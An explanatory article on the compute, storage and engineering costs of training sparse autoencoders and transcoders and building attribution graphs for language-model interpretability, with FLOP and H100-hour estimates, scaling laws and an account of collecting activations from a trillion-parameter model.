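# The compute and engineering cost of dictionary learning and circuit tracing in large language models

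## What is being built, and what has to be paid for?

Dictionary learning and circuit tracing are methods of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. Dictionary learning represents the numbers a language model computes internally as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. People can often recognise what a unit responds to, such as legal language or Hebrew text. Circuit tracing maps how these units affect one another when the model produces a particular output.

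For both methods, researchers usually have to start by using compute to train a second network on the language model's internal activations. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained a public collection of these networks for Google's Gemma 2 models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

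### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. For example, the small model Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, vectors 2,304 numbers long, and 2,614,636,800 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025).

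Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. In outline, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the block's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, stress that each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of everything that came before, which researchers call the residual stream.

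An activation here is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the MLP output in layer 5. Each token therefore yields many activations. Lieberum and colleagues used three points in each layer, which gives 78 possible places to train a dictionary in Gemma 2 2B.

### Why researchers train dictionaries

Reading a network neuron by neuron often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. How far this rules out analysis using neurons is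 debatable. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) expect that even maps drawn with raw neurons would yield useful insights.

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to find the combinations. Bricken and colleagues split the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 units, which a human evaluator, working blind, scored as much easier to interpret than the neurons. Recovering 4,096 unknowns from 512 numbers is feasible only because nearly all of the unknowns are zero for any given token. Even then, the exact problem is computationally hard, and after trying several classical methods they chose a cruder one, partly because it could handle very large datasets. They trained it on 8 billion activations and found that more data made the units sharper.

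Anthropic named engineering rather than science as the next main obstacle in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, its summary of its dictionary learning work for general readers. The science has proved less settled than this suggested, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, but the engineering obstacle was real.

### The sparse autoencoder

The cruder method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with a single hidden layer that takes in an activation $x$ and puts out an approximation of it, $\hat{x}$:

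$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The few nonzero numbers in $f(x)$ are the strengths of the active units, which are called latents. (Many papers call latents features, but Lieberum and colleagues reserve "feature" for concepts that the language model itself may represent.) The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. These directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and together form the dictionary, though "dictionary" is also a general name for SAEs and their relatives. The number of latents is the dictionary's width.

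The narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope have 16,384 latents. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the encoder and decoder matrices of such an SAE each have 16,384 × 2,304 entries, or about 75 million weights in total. The widest SAEs have about a million latents and 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the whole language model, and each covers only one point in one layer.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

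$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Bricken and colleagues set $\sigma$ to ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and $S$ to the sum of the latents' strengths. That penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, which harms the reconstruction. Two later activation functions avoid this.

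- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied at OpenAI, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero. Since $k$ fixes the number of active latents directly, the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- **JumpReLU**, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. The penalty falls on the number of active latents, and because that number changes in jumps, the training procedure has to estimate the gradient for the thresholds.

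Researchers judge a trained dictionary mainly by its L0 and its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). L0 is the average number of latents active per token, either in one layer or summed over all layers, so comparisons between papers need to account for which definition each uses. FVU is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target, so lower is better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, with a given training method and width, one can rarely make the latents sparser without worsening the reconstruction. A wider dictionary eases this trade-off, which is a large part of why costs rise.

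Extra width can also be wasted on dead latents, which no longer activate on any input but still take up memory and computation. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% with them in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and covered one layer of GPT-4. Even a dictionary this large may miss a good deal. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

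### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE shows what is present at one point in the network, but not how the next MLP block transforms it. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that following one SAE latent's effect on another through such a block may require tracking an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A per-layer transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which requires many more decoder parameters.

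Once transcoders replace the MLP blocks, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows the linear effects that active latents have on each other and on the output for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In their graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote the right initial in the right position, and these feed the output. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens and for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. It doesn't show why the model attended to those words, because the method holds attention fixed.

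### From FLOPs to H100-hours

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes about two FLOPs per matrix entry. Converting a FLOP count into a cost in money requires the speed of a machine, usually the H100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic for the faster version of the H100. That figure assumes a hardware shortcut for matrices with many zeros. Ordinary dictionary training does not use this shortcut, so the relevant peak is half as high, or about $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second.

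No program reaches the peak for long. Utilisation is the share of it that a program achieves, and 50% is a reasonable assumption for well-tuned code: Lieberum and colleagues measured about 50.8% for an SAE with 131,000 latents, on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At 50%, an H100 performs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so

$$\text{H100-hours} \approx \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{1.8 \times 10^{18}}$$

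where an H100-hour is one hour on one H100. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million latents in total and 1 billion training tokens, takes $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Division gives 211 H100-hours, and they state roughly 210. Their example for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, comes to $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or some 3,800 H100-hours.

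These estimates are for code that keeps the GPU busy. At 10% utilisation, the smaller job would take over 1,000 H100-hours for the same number of FLOPs. Dictionary training is prone to low utilisation because dictionaries are shallow networks that finish each training step quickly and then need the next batch of data.

### The pipeline and its bill

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) combines the whole procedure, from the first activation to the finished graph, in one open-source library. The order of its steps is a good guide to where compute and engineering effort are needed.

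**Collecting activations.** Researchers run the language model over a large body of text and record its activations. At two FLOPs per weight per token, Gemma 2 2B needs about $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs for a billion tokens. That takes three H100-hours at 50% utilisation, compared with 210 for training the CLT. Disk space is a bigger problem. One 2,304-number activation takes 9 kilobytes in 32-bit precision, and Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in all (more than 20 million gigabytes). Recording every layer takes no more FLOPs than recording one, as Ameisen and colleagues observe, but it multiplies network traffic by the number of layers. Researchers can avoid storing activations by computing them during training, but then they have to run the model again for each new training run.

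Training the dictionary takes the bulk of the FLOPs in most projects and determines how much GPU memory is needed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, which must hold the dictionary's parameters, their gradients, intermediate results and the optimizer state (the running averages that the Adam training algorithm keeps for every parameter). A dictionary too large for one GPU has to be split across several, commonly by giving each a share of the latents. The GPUs must then add up their partial reconstructions for every batch, which adds network traffic. Standard code also multiplies by the whole decoder even though most latents are zero. Sparse decoding avoids this by computing the reconstruction from only the active latents.

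Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. Projects usually need more than one training run. The count for Gemma Scope's main release is a little over 400 SAEs, but Lieberum and colleagues published more than 2,000 because they trained several at different levels of sparsity for each location in the model and each width.

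A group that can use someone else's dictionary avoids both of these costs. For example, Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

The latents in a new dictionary have no labels. In automated interpretation, software collects the passages on which each latent is most active, and a language model writes a description from them. The description can be tested by having a model predict the latent's activity from it alone. This work requires additional FLOPs, or fees for a commercial model, and both increase with the number of latents.

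Each prompt needs its own attribution graph, so researchers spend compute on every prompt they study, but they can reuse the trained dictionary for all of their graphs. Building a graph mainly requires passes through the language model, with the dictionary also held in GPU memory.

Graphs need to be checked against the original model because the transcoder is a stand-in and may reach the right answer by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues suppress or amplify latents inside the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. They found broad agreement, with some deviations. These tests take little computation but a lot of labour. Even after automatic pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones, and none of the automatic methods they tried for grouping related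 latents was good enough to replace grouping by hand.

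## How much compute does one sparse autoencoder need?

The compute needed to train an SAE depends on its width, the length of the activations and the number of training tokens. Call the width $m$ and the activation length $d$. The encoder and decoder have $2md$ weights between them, and running a token through them takes two FLOPs per weight. Training then works backwards through the same matrices, which takes about four more: two to find how each weight should change, and two to pass the error signal on to whatever came before. At six FLOPs per weight,

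$$\text{training FLOPs per token} \approx 6 \times 2md = 12md$$

This estimate is slightly too high because nothing before the encoder is being trained, so a program can skip passing the error signal back through the encoder. That lowers the count to $10md$. The formula also ignores weight updates, but these add little because they happen only once per batch of several thousand tokens. The assumption that the arithmetic is dense, with no sparse decoding, matters more.

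A forward pass through the language model adds about $2N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is its number of parameters, or $5.2 \times 10^9$ for Gemma 2 2B. Training an SAE with 16,384 latents on its 2,304-number activations takes $4.5 \times 10^8$, less than a tenth as much. The two costs are equal when $12md = 2N$, or

$$m = \frac{N}{6d} = \frac{2.61 \times 10^9}{6 \times 2{,}304} \approx 189{,}000$$

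The table gives the cost of the SAE alone, at 50% utilisation. The forward pass adds 2.9 H100-hours per billion tokens, whatever the width.

| Width | SAE training FLOPs per token | Multiple of the model's forward pass | H100-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | $4.5 \times 10^8$ | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 65,536 | $1.8 \times 10^9$ | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 189,000 | $5.2 \times 10^9$ | 1 | 2.9 |
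| 1,048,576 | $2.9 \times 10^{10}$ | 5.5 | 16 |

For a dictionary halfway up the network, the program can stop the forward pass there, which lowers the break-even width to about 95,000. The break-even width rises in larger models because the number of parameters grows much faster than the length of the activation vectors.

Small SAEs are very cheap to train. Suppose a researcher trains six SAEs of width 16,384 on Gemma 2 2B, each at a different level of sparsity, using the same 200 million tokens. The forward pass takes $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs and the six SAEs together take $5.4 \times 10^{17}$, for a total of about 0.9 H100-hours, or 0.6 if the forward pass stops halfway. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per H100-hour, the formula gives a cost of between 1.20 and 1.80 dollars. One SAE researcher's informal estimate for this job, including activations, is about one dollar, which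 is about right for efficient code. These figures assume that the six SAEs share activations. Running the whole model again for each SAE would raise the total to 3.8 H100-hours.

### Wider dictionaries need more tokens

A wider SAE needs more compute for each token and also needs more tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both measured this in 2024. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens required grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $m$ is the number of latents. Since the compute per token is proportional to $m$, the total for GPT-4 grows as $m^{1.65}$. Doubling the width therefore takes about three times as much compute, and ten times the width takes about 45 times as much. They point out that this trend must eventually break down, because if tokens kept growing more slowly than latents, each latent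 would end up with almost no training signal.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) instead looked for the width and number of training steps that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget, using Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. As the budget increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. This agrees with the OpenAI result, although the paper warns that the trend may change at higher budgets.

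How much does the extra compute buy? For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, with $k$ latents active on each token, Gao and colleagues fitted the FVU as

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln m \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln m} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second does not contain $m$ at all, so it is an error floor that extra width cannot lower. With 50 active latents the formula becomes

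$$L \approx 1.68\, m^{-0.181} + 0.19$$

By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents leaves 48% of the variance unexplained, and one with a million latents leaves 33%. That reduction takes 64 times the width and, if compute grows as $m^{1.65}$, about 950 times the compute. The dictionaries in their plot have on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the value for a million is an extrapolation. With $k$ held constant, larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error, and the error falls more slowly as width increases.

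OpenAI trained its 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. It has not published the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, but the dense formula gives $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or about 4,500 H100-hours, for every thousand dimensions. If the length were 10,000, which is only a guess, the total would be about 45,000 H100-hours.

Gao and colleagues report a figure of 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute for this SAE. The figure measures how well GPT-4 still predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions, not how much compute the SAE took to train. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, but that measure compares the damage from the reconstructions with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, which harms the model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well.

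### Scaling results since 2024

Both 2024 studies looked at a single layer of each model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) used 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope to fit separate scaling laws at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent for width varied with depth. Five-sixths of the way up, it was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 found at the same depth in GPT-4. It was lower in the middle and final layers, so extra width helps less there.

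They explain the difference by the shape of the activations. An SAE approximates each activation by adding up a few directions, which works less well where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface. In Gemma, curvature predicted the exponent better than depth did. To separate the possible causes, they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell with SAE width, and its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The Gemma exponents are rough, since only two widths were available at every layer and the wider SAEs had trained on more tokens.

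The number of tokens needed is also uncertain. Zaher and colleagues calculate that, if tokens must grow as $m^{0.65}$, the million-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope needed about 60 billion tokens, but they were trained on 16 billion. Scaling down from the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE with the same exponent gives less than 7 billion. The exponent gives only the growth rate, so each estimate also depends on the run it starts from. The two runs used different models and may not have been equally close to convergence. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 2B would take about 110 H100-hours at the lower estimate and 970 at the higher one.

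Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the total number of activations an SAE trains on separately from the number of distinct ones, though the two usually change together. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with widths from 16,000 to 128,000 latents, and in some runs they repeated the same activations up to 128 times. Adding distinct activations helped up to a point, after which repeats were nearly as good as new ones. In the longest runs, of 1.28 billion tokens, that point came at about 20 million distinct activations for the narrowest SAE and 160 million for the widest. Both are around 1,200 per latent, so the number of distinct activations needed grew in proportion to width.

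Reusing stored activations saves forward passes through the language model, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the SAE itself. At the narrowest SAE width, running Llama-3.1 8B takes about 20 times as much compute per token as training the SAE. By Koriagin and colleagues' formula, training this SAE on the same 20 million activations 64 times cuts total compute about 16-fold compared with using fresh activations throughout. For the widest SAE, which needs more varied data and more compute to train, the reduction is only about 2.7-fold. These figures are idealised, since Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

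Their fitted law also indicates when width is the better use of compute and when data is. With $m$ in thousands of latents and $T$ in millions of tokens,

$$\text{explained variance} = 0.760 - 0.328\,m^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T^{-0.477}$$

where explained variance is one minus the FVU and a repeated token counts for less than a fresh one. After 1.28 billion fresh tokens, an SAE with 16,000 latents loses 8.5 percentage points to its limited width and only 1.5 to limited data. At that stage more tokens would be largely wasted on it. At 128,000 latents the loss from width is down to about 3 points.

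The ceiling of 0.760 means that an SAE with 32 active latents per token leaves at least 24% of the variance unexplained, no matter how wide it is or how long it is trained. The OpenAI formula gives 20% for GPT-4 at the same sparsity. This close agreement is reassuring because the models and laboratories differ, but both ceilings are extrapolations beyond the SAEs that the researchers trained. Koriagin and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

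### How rare a concept can a dictionary capture?

Researchers usually want a latent for each concept they might care about, and reconstruction error is a proxy for that. Templeton and colleagues tested for such latents more directly, using three SAEs trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The proportion of dead latents was 2%, 35% and 65% respectively, so the widest SAE had only about 12 million latents in use. By the end of its training, nearly two-thirds of its dense arithmetic went to dead latents.

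"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a concept had its own latent by giving Claude a phrase that named the concept and taking the five latents that responded most strongly. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether any description singled out the concept. Wider SAEs covered more concepts, but coverage remained incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

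Most of the concepts without their own latent were rare. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared coverage with how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. For all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. The 34-million-latent SAE had about 12 million living latents, so that frequency was slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion living latents.

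If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to form a latent for it, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, $m$. Total compute then grows as $m^2$, faster than the $m^{1.65}$ from OpenAI's measurements. The constant 1,200 distinct activations per latent in the Llama experiments fits $m^2$ growth, though those dictionaries were hundreds of times narrower than the widest one for Claude.

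The relation is approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted words, so mentions of the verb "lead" inflated the count for the metal. The text they used to train the SAEs also closely resembled Claude's training data, so they could not tell whether a concept was missing because it was rare in the SAE's data or in Claude's. If the SAE's data is the limit, researchers interested in virology could save compute by training a much smaller SAE on text about virology. When an SAE has no latent for a concept, a combination of other latents may still capture the information. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

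### Would finding every concept cost more than training the model?

Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every concept, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all of them in all layers would take much more compute than training the language model. Anthropic repeated this in its announcement, calling a full set "cost-prohibitive" with the methods of the time. Neither text includes a calculation of the compute needed, but a rough one is possible.

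Training a language model also takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. The cost of an SAE relative to the cost of the model is therefore the ratio of their sizes times the ratio of their training tokens:

$$\frac{\text{SAE training}}{\text{model training}} \approx \frac{2md}{N} \times \frac{T_{\text{SAE}}}{T_{\text{model}}}$$

If capturing concepts that appear once in a billion tokens takes a billion latents, an SAE on just one of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would have 4.6 trillion weights, about 1,760 times as many as the model has parameters. The 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE was trained on about 2,400 tokens per latent. At that rate, the Gemma SAE would need 2.4 trillion tokens, and training it would take about 2,100 times as much compute as training Gemma, assuming Gemma was trained on 2 trillion tokens. If the number of tokens grew only as $m^{0.65}$ from the GPT-4 run, where $m$ is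 the number of latents, the multiple would still be about 500.

So the claim holds comfortably for this target if training is dense, and it holds for more modest targets too. At 2,400 tokens per latent, training an SAE on one layer takes as much compute as training the whole of Gemma 2 2B once the SAE has about 22 million latents. SAEs on all 26 layers together reach that amount at about 4 million latents each. Even with no dead latents, dictionaries of that size would tend to miss concepts that appear less than once in 4 million tokens. For a larger model, an SAE of the same width would take a smaller fraction of the model's training compute, but the model probably also represents more concepts.

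OpenAI's results point the same way. Gao and colleagues fitted the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute, $C$, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

At this rate, halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes nearly 4,000 times the compute. An SAE for one layer trained with as much compute as GPT-4 ($C = 1$) would leave about 15% of the variance unexplained. This extrapolates far beyond the fitted data, since their runs used roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They also doubt that errors are fully comparable across widths, because having more latents to select from makes a low error easier to reach.

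The weak point of the claim is the phrase "every concept". Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many concepts Claude represents, and were unsure whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. The claim was also about the methods of 2024. They suggested that the compute could be reduced by making SAEs more efficient, for example by using only part of the dictionary for each token, or by learning rare concepts from less data.

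The calculation could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that every extra latent finds a new concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines one way this assumption could fail. Some concepts may take up a curve or surface instead of a single direction, as the days of the week might lie around a circle. An SAE can lower its loss by covering the circle with many latents, each covering a short arc. If the concept is common, this can reduce the loss more than adding a latent for a rare concept.

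In their model, the $i$-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the SAE's width $m$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and a growing share of latents goes to concepts the SAE has already found. In one simulation, where only the most common concept attracted extra latents in this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts.

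Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real language models. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents activate in two Gemma Scope SAEs. But they treat the measured slopes, 0.57 and 0.74, as $\alpha$, although they define the slope as $1+\alpha$. By that definition, $\alpha$ would be negative and there would be no crowding, at least over the range of latents they measured. Their other evidence is also fairly encouraging. When they let the strength of an artificial concept vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. And in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few latents pointed in nearly the same direction as another, whereas crowding should produce many such pairs.

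## What does it take to collect and store activations?

Running the language model is often the cheaper part of the computation, but it produces a very large amount of data. The space needed is a product of five numbers:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{vectors per layer} \times \text{dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

An SAE needs one activation vector per token. A per-layer transcoder needs two, the MLP block's input and output, and a CLT needs both at every layer. An activation vector from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so it takes 4,608 bytes in 16-bit precision. A token is typically about four characters of English text, so storing one vector per token takes roughly a thousand times as much space as storing the text.

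The table applies the formula, without compression, to five cases. The Llama row matches the CLT that Draye and colleagues trained. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base in *Cross-Layer TopK*. The Kimi row comes from *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI.

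| Model | Recorded for each token | Tokens | Space at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream at one layer | 1 billion | 4.6 TB |
| Gemma 2 2B | MLP input and output at 26 layers | 1 billion | 240 TB |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MLP input and output at 16 layers | 300 million | 39 TB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Residual stream at one layer | 3 billion | 43 TB |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MLP input and output at 36 layers | 3.2 billion | 1,890 TB |

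Suites that cover many models and layers need far more storage. Gemma Scope used 20 pebibytes for activations, and its successor used 110 petabytes.

### Saving activations or recomputing them

Zhuo and colleagues avoided storing those 1,890 TB by computing activations during training and discarding them after use. Ameisen and colleagues instead saved activations to a distributed file system and loaded them during training. CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, supports both methods.

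Computing activations during dictionary training requires repeating the language model's forward pass for every training run and keeping the model in GPU memory throughout. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision takes up 16 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which is tolerable. But Goodfire needed eight GPUs to run Kimi K2, and this approach would occupy all eight until the dictionary was finished.

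Draye and colleagues timed both methods and found that reading saved activations was the fastest way to supply the training program. Saving them takes extra time once, so it pays only after a certain number of uses. Suppose that computing an activation during training takes time $c$, computing and saving it takes $w$, and reading it back takes $r$. If $P$ machines save activations in parallel, saving is faster overall once the number of uses $n$ satisfies

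$$n > \frac{w}{P\,(c - r)}$$

Draye and colleagues plot the break-even point for several numbers of parallel workers but do not state the values. In a hypothetical case where saving activations takes twice as long as computing them, and reading them takes a tenth as long as computing them, saving is faster from the third use with one machine and from the first use with four.

Running machines in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce GPU-hours, so each activation in the example must still be used three times for saving to be worthwhile by that measure. Draye and colleagues used each activation about once in their Llama run, because they trained on roughly as many tokens as they had saved. Saving would have lowered the total GPU time only if they trained more CLTs on the same stored activations.

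Storage also costs money for as long as the data exist. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, an older forum post, reports that Amazon's snapshot storage costs about 1.71 dollars per terabyte per day and that Amazon's object storage is cheaper for the same reading speed. At the snapshot price, keeping a billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B costs about 8 dollars a day. Computing them again takes 2.9 H100-hours, or about 6 dollars at the rental price of 2 dollars per hour assumed earlier. Even if storage cost half as much, recomputing would be cheaper when the next run is more than a day or two away.

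Storing activations instead of recomputing them makes more sense for larger models, because the computation per token grows much faster than the length of the activation. Goodfire's collection took about 480 GPU-hours, which would cost $960 at the same rental price. Storing its 33 TB of compressed data would cost $56 a day, so 17 days of storage would cost as much as collecting the data again.

Saving activations is much more attractive when training reuses a small set of them. Koriagin and colleagues' narrowest SAE needed about 20 million distinct activations, which the training program read 64 times each. These activations take up 164 GB, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive, while 1.28 billion activations without repeats would take up 10.5 TB. The 160 million for their widest SAE take up 1.3 TB.

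The disk must also be fast enough to keep the GPU busy. At 50% utilisation, an H100 trains an SAE of width $m$ on $5 \times 10^{14} / 12md$ tokens per second. Each token brings $2d$ bytes with it, so the activation length $d$ cancels out:

$$\text{reading speed} = \frac{5 \times 10^{14}}{12md} \times 2d \approx \frac{8.3 \times 10^{13}}{m} \text{ bytes per second}$$

On an H100, training an SAE with a million latents requires reading only 80 megabytes of activations per second. An SAE with 16,384 latents requires 5 gigabytes per second, five times the speed of the cloud disk that the forum post priced at about 11 dollars a day. Slower GPUs need less bandwidth. The post's SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, read only about 50 megabytes per second. Training several narrow SAEs at once from the same stream lowers the requirement on an H100, because the GPU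 does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. Six SAEs with 16,384 latents each would need 0.85 gigabytes per second, which is within the disk's speed.

### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Running a trillion-parameter model efficiently takes substantial engineering. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of such a model to train an SAE. At 100 tokens per second, the speed Goodfire gives for a naive approach, this would take 347 days. Its engineers instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a language model for many users at once). One node of eight GPUs then processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations, and ten nodes finished the job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week, or up to 13,000 GPU-hours instead of 480.

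Collection is fast partly because the model only processes finished text. Processing existing text, called prefill, is much faster per token than generating new text, called decode, because prefill handles many tokens together. During decode, the model produces one token at a time, and the GPUs must reread its weights from memory at each step, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Prefill on a finished text gives the same activations, apart from rounding, that the model would compute while writing it, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Researchers who want activations from the model's own reasoning can have it generate the text first, but the generation time is additional to Goodfire's six hours.

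The next difficulty is getting the activations off the GPUs. SGLang splits Kimi K2 across eight GPUs, and each computes only part of a layer's result. Goodfire records the residual stream just after the GPUs have combined their parts of the MLP output, when the complete vector is available. Recording earlier could have required extra code to combine the parts.

Goodfire's program saves activations while the model keeps running, because the GPUs would be idle much of the time if the model had to wait for every batch to reach the disk. The program first copies the batch to a reserved area of GPU memory. This is quick because the data stay on the GPU, and the model can move on to the next batch. A separate thread waits for the copy to finish and then transfers it to main memory, which the program has reserved in advance and locked in place so that the GPU can write to it directly. Another thread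 compresses the activations and writes them to disk, and it can run slower than the model for a while without stopping it.

Keeping track of which activation belongs to which token takes more work. SGLang keeps the GPUs busy with continuous batching, which joins tokens from whatever texts are waiting into one long row. A batch might contain the end of one document, the whole of another and the beginning of a third. SGLang also uses chunked prefill, which cuts long documents into pieces and processes them in separate batches. A document's activations can therefore arrive in several fragments, mixed with those of other documents.

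Goodfire's writing thread splits each batch into fragments at document boundaries. It finds each token's position in the document by adding its position in the fragment to the fragment's starting position, and saves the result with a document identifier. The researchers later use this information to look up the passages on which each latent is most active. The SAE's training loss depends only on the activations, so an error of one position would leave the reconstruction error unchanged but make latents appear to respond to the wrong words.

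Faster inference software does not always speed up activation collection. Tilde Research tried much faster engines for *Activault*, its open-source tool that saves activations to cloud object storage, and gained almost nothing because the model was already producing activations far faster than they could be uploaded.

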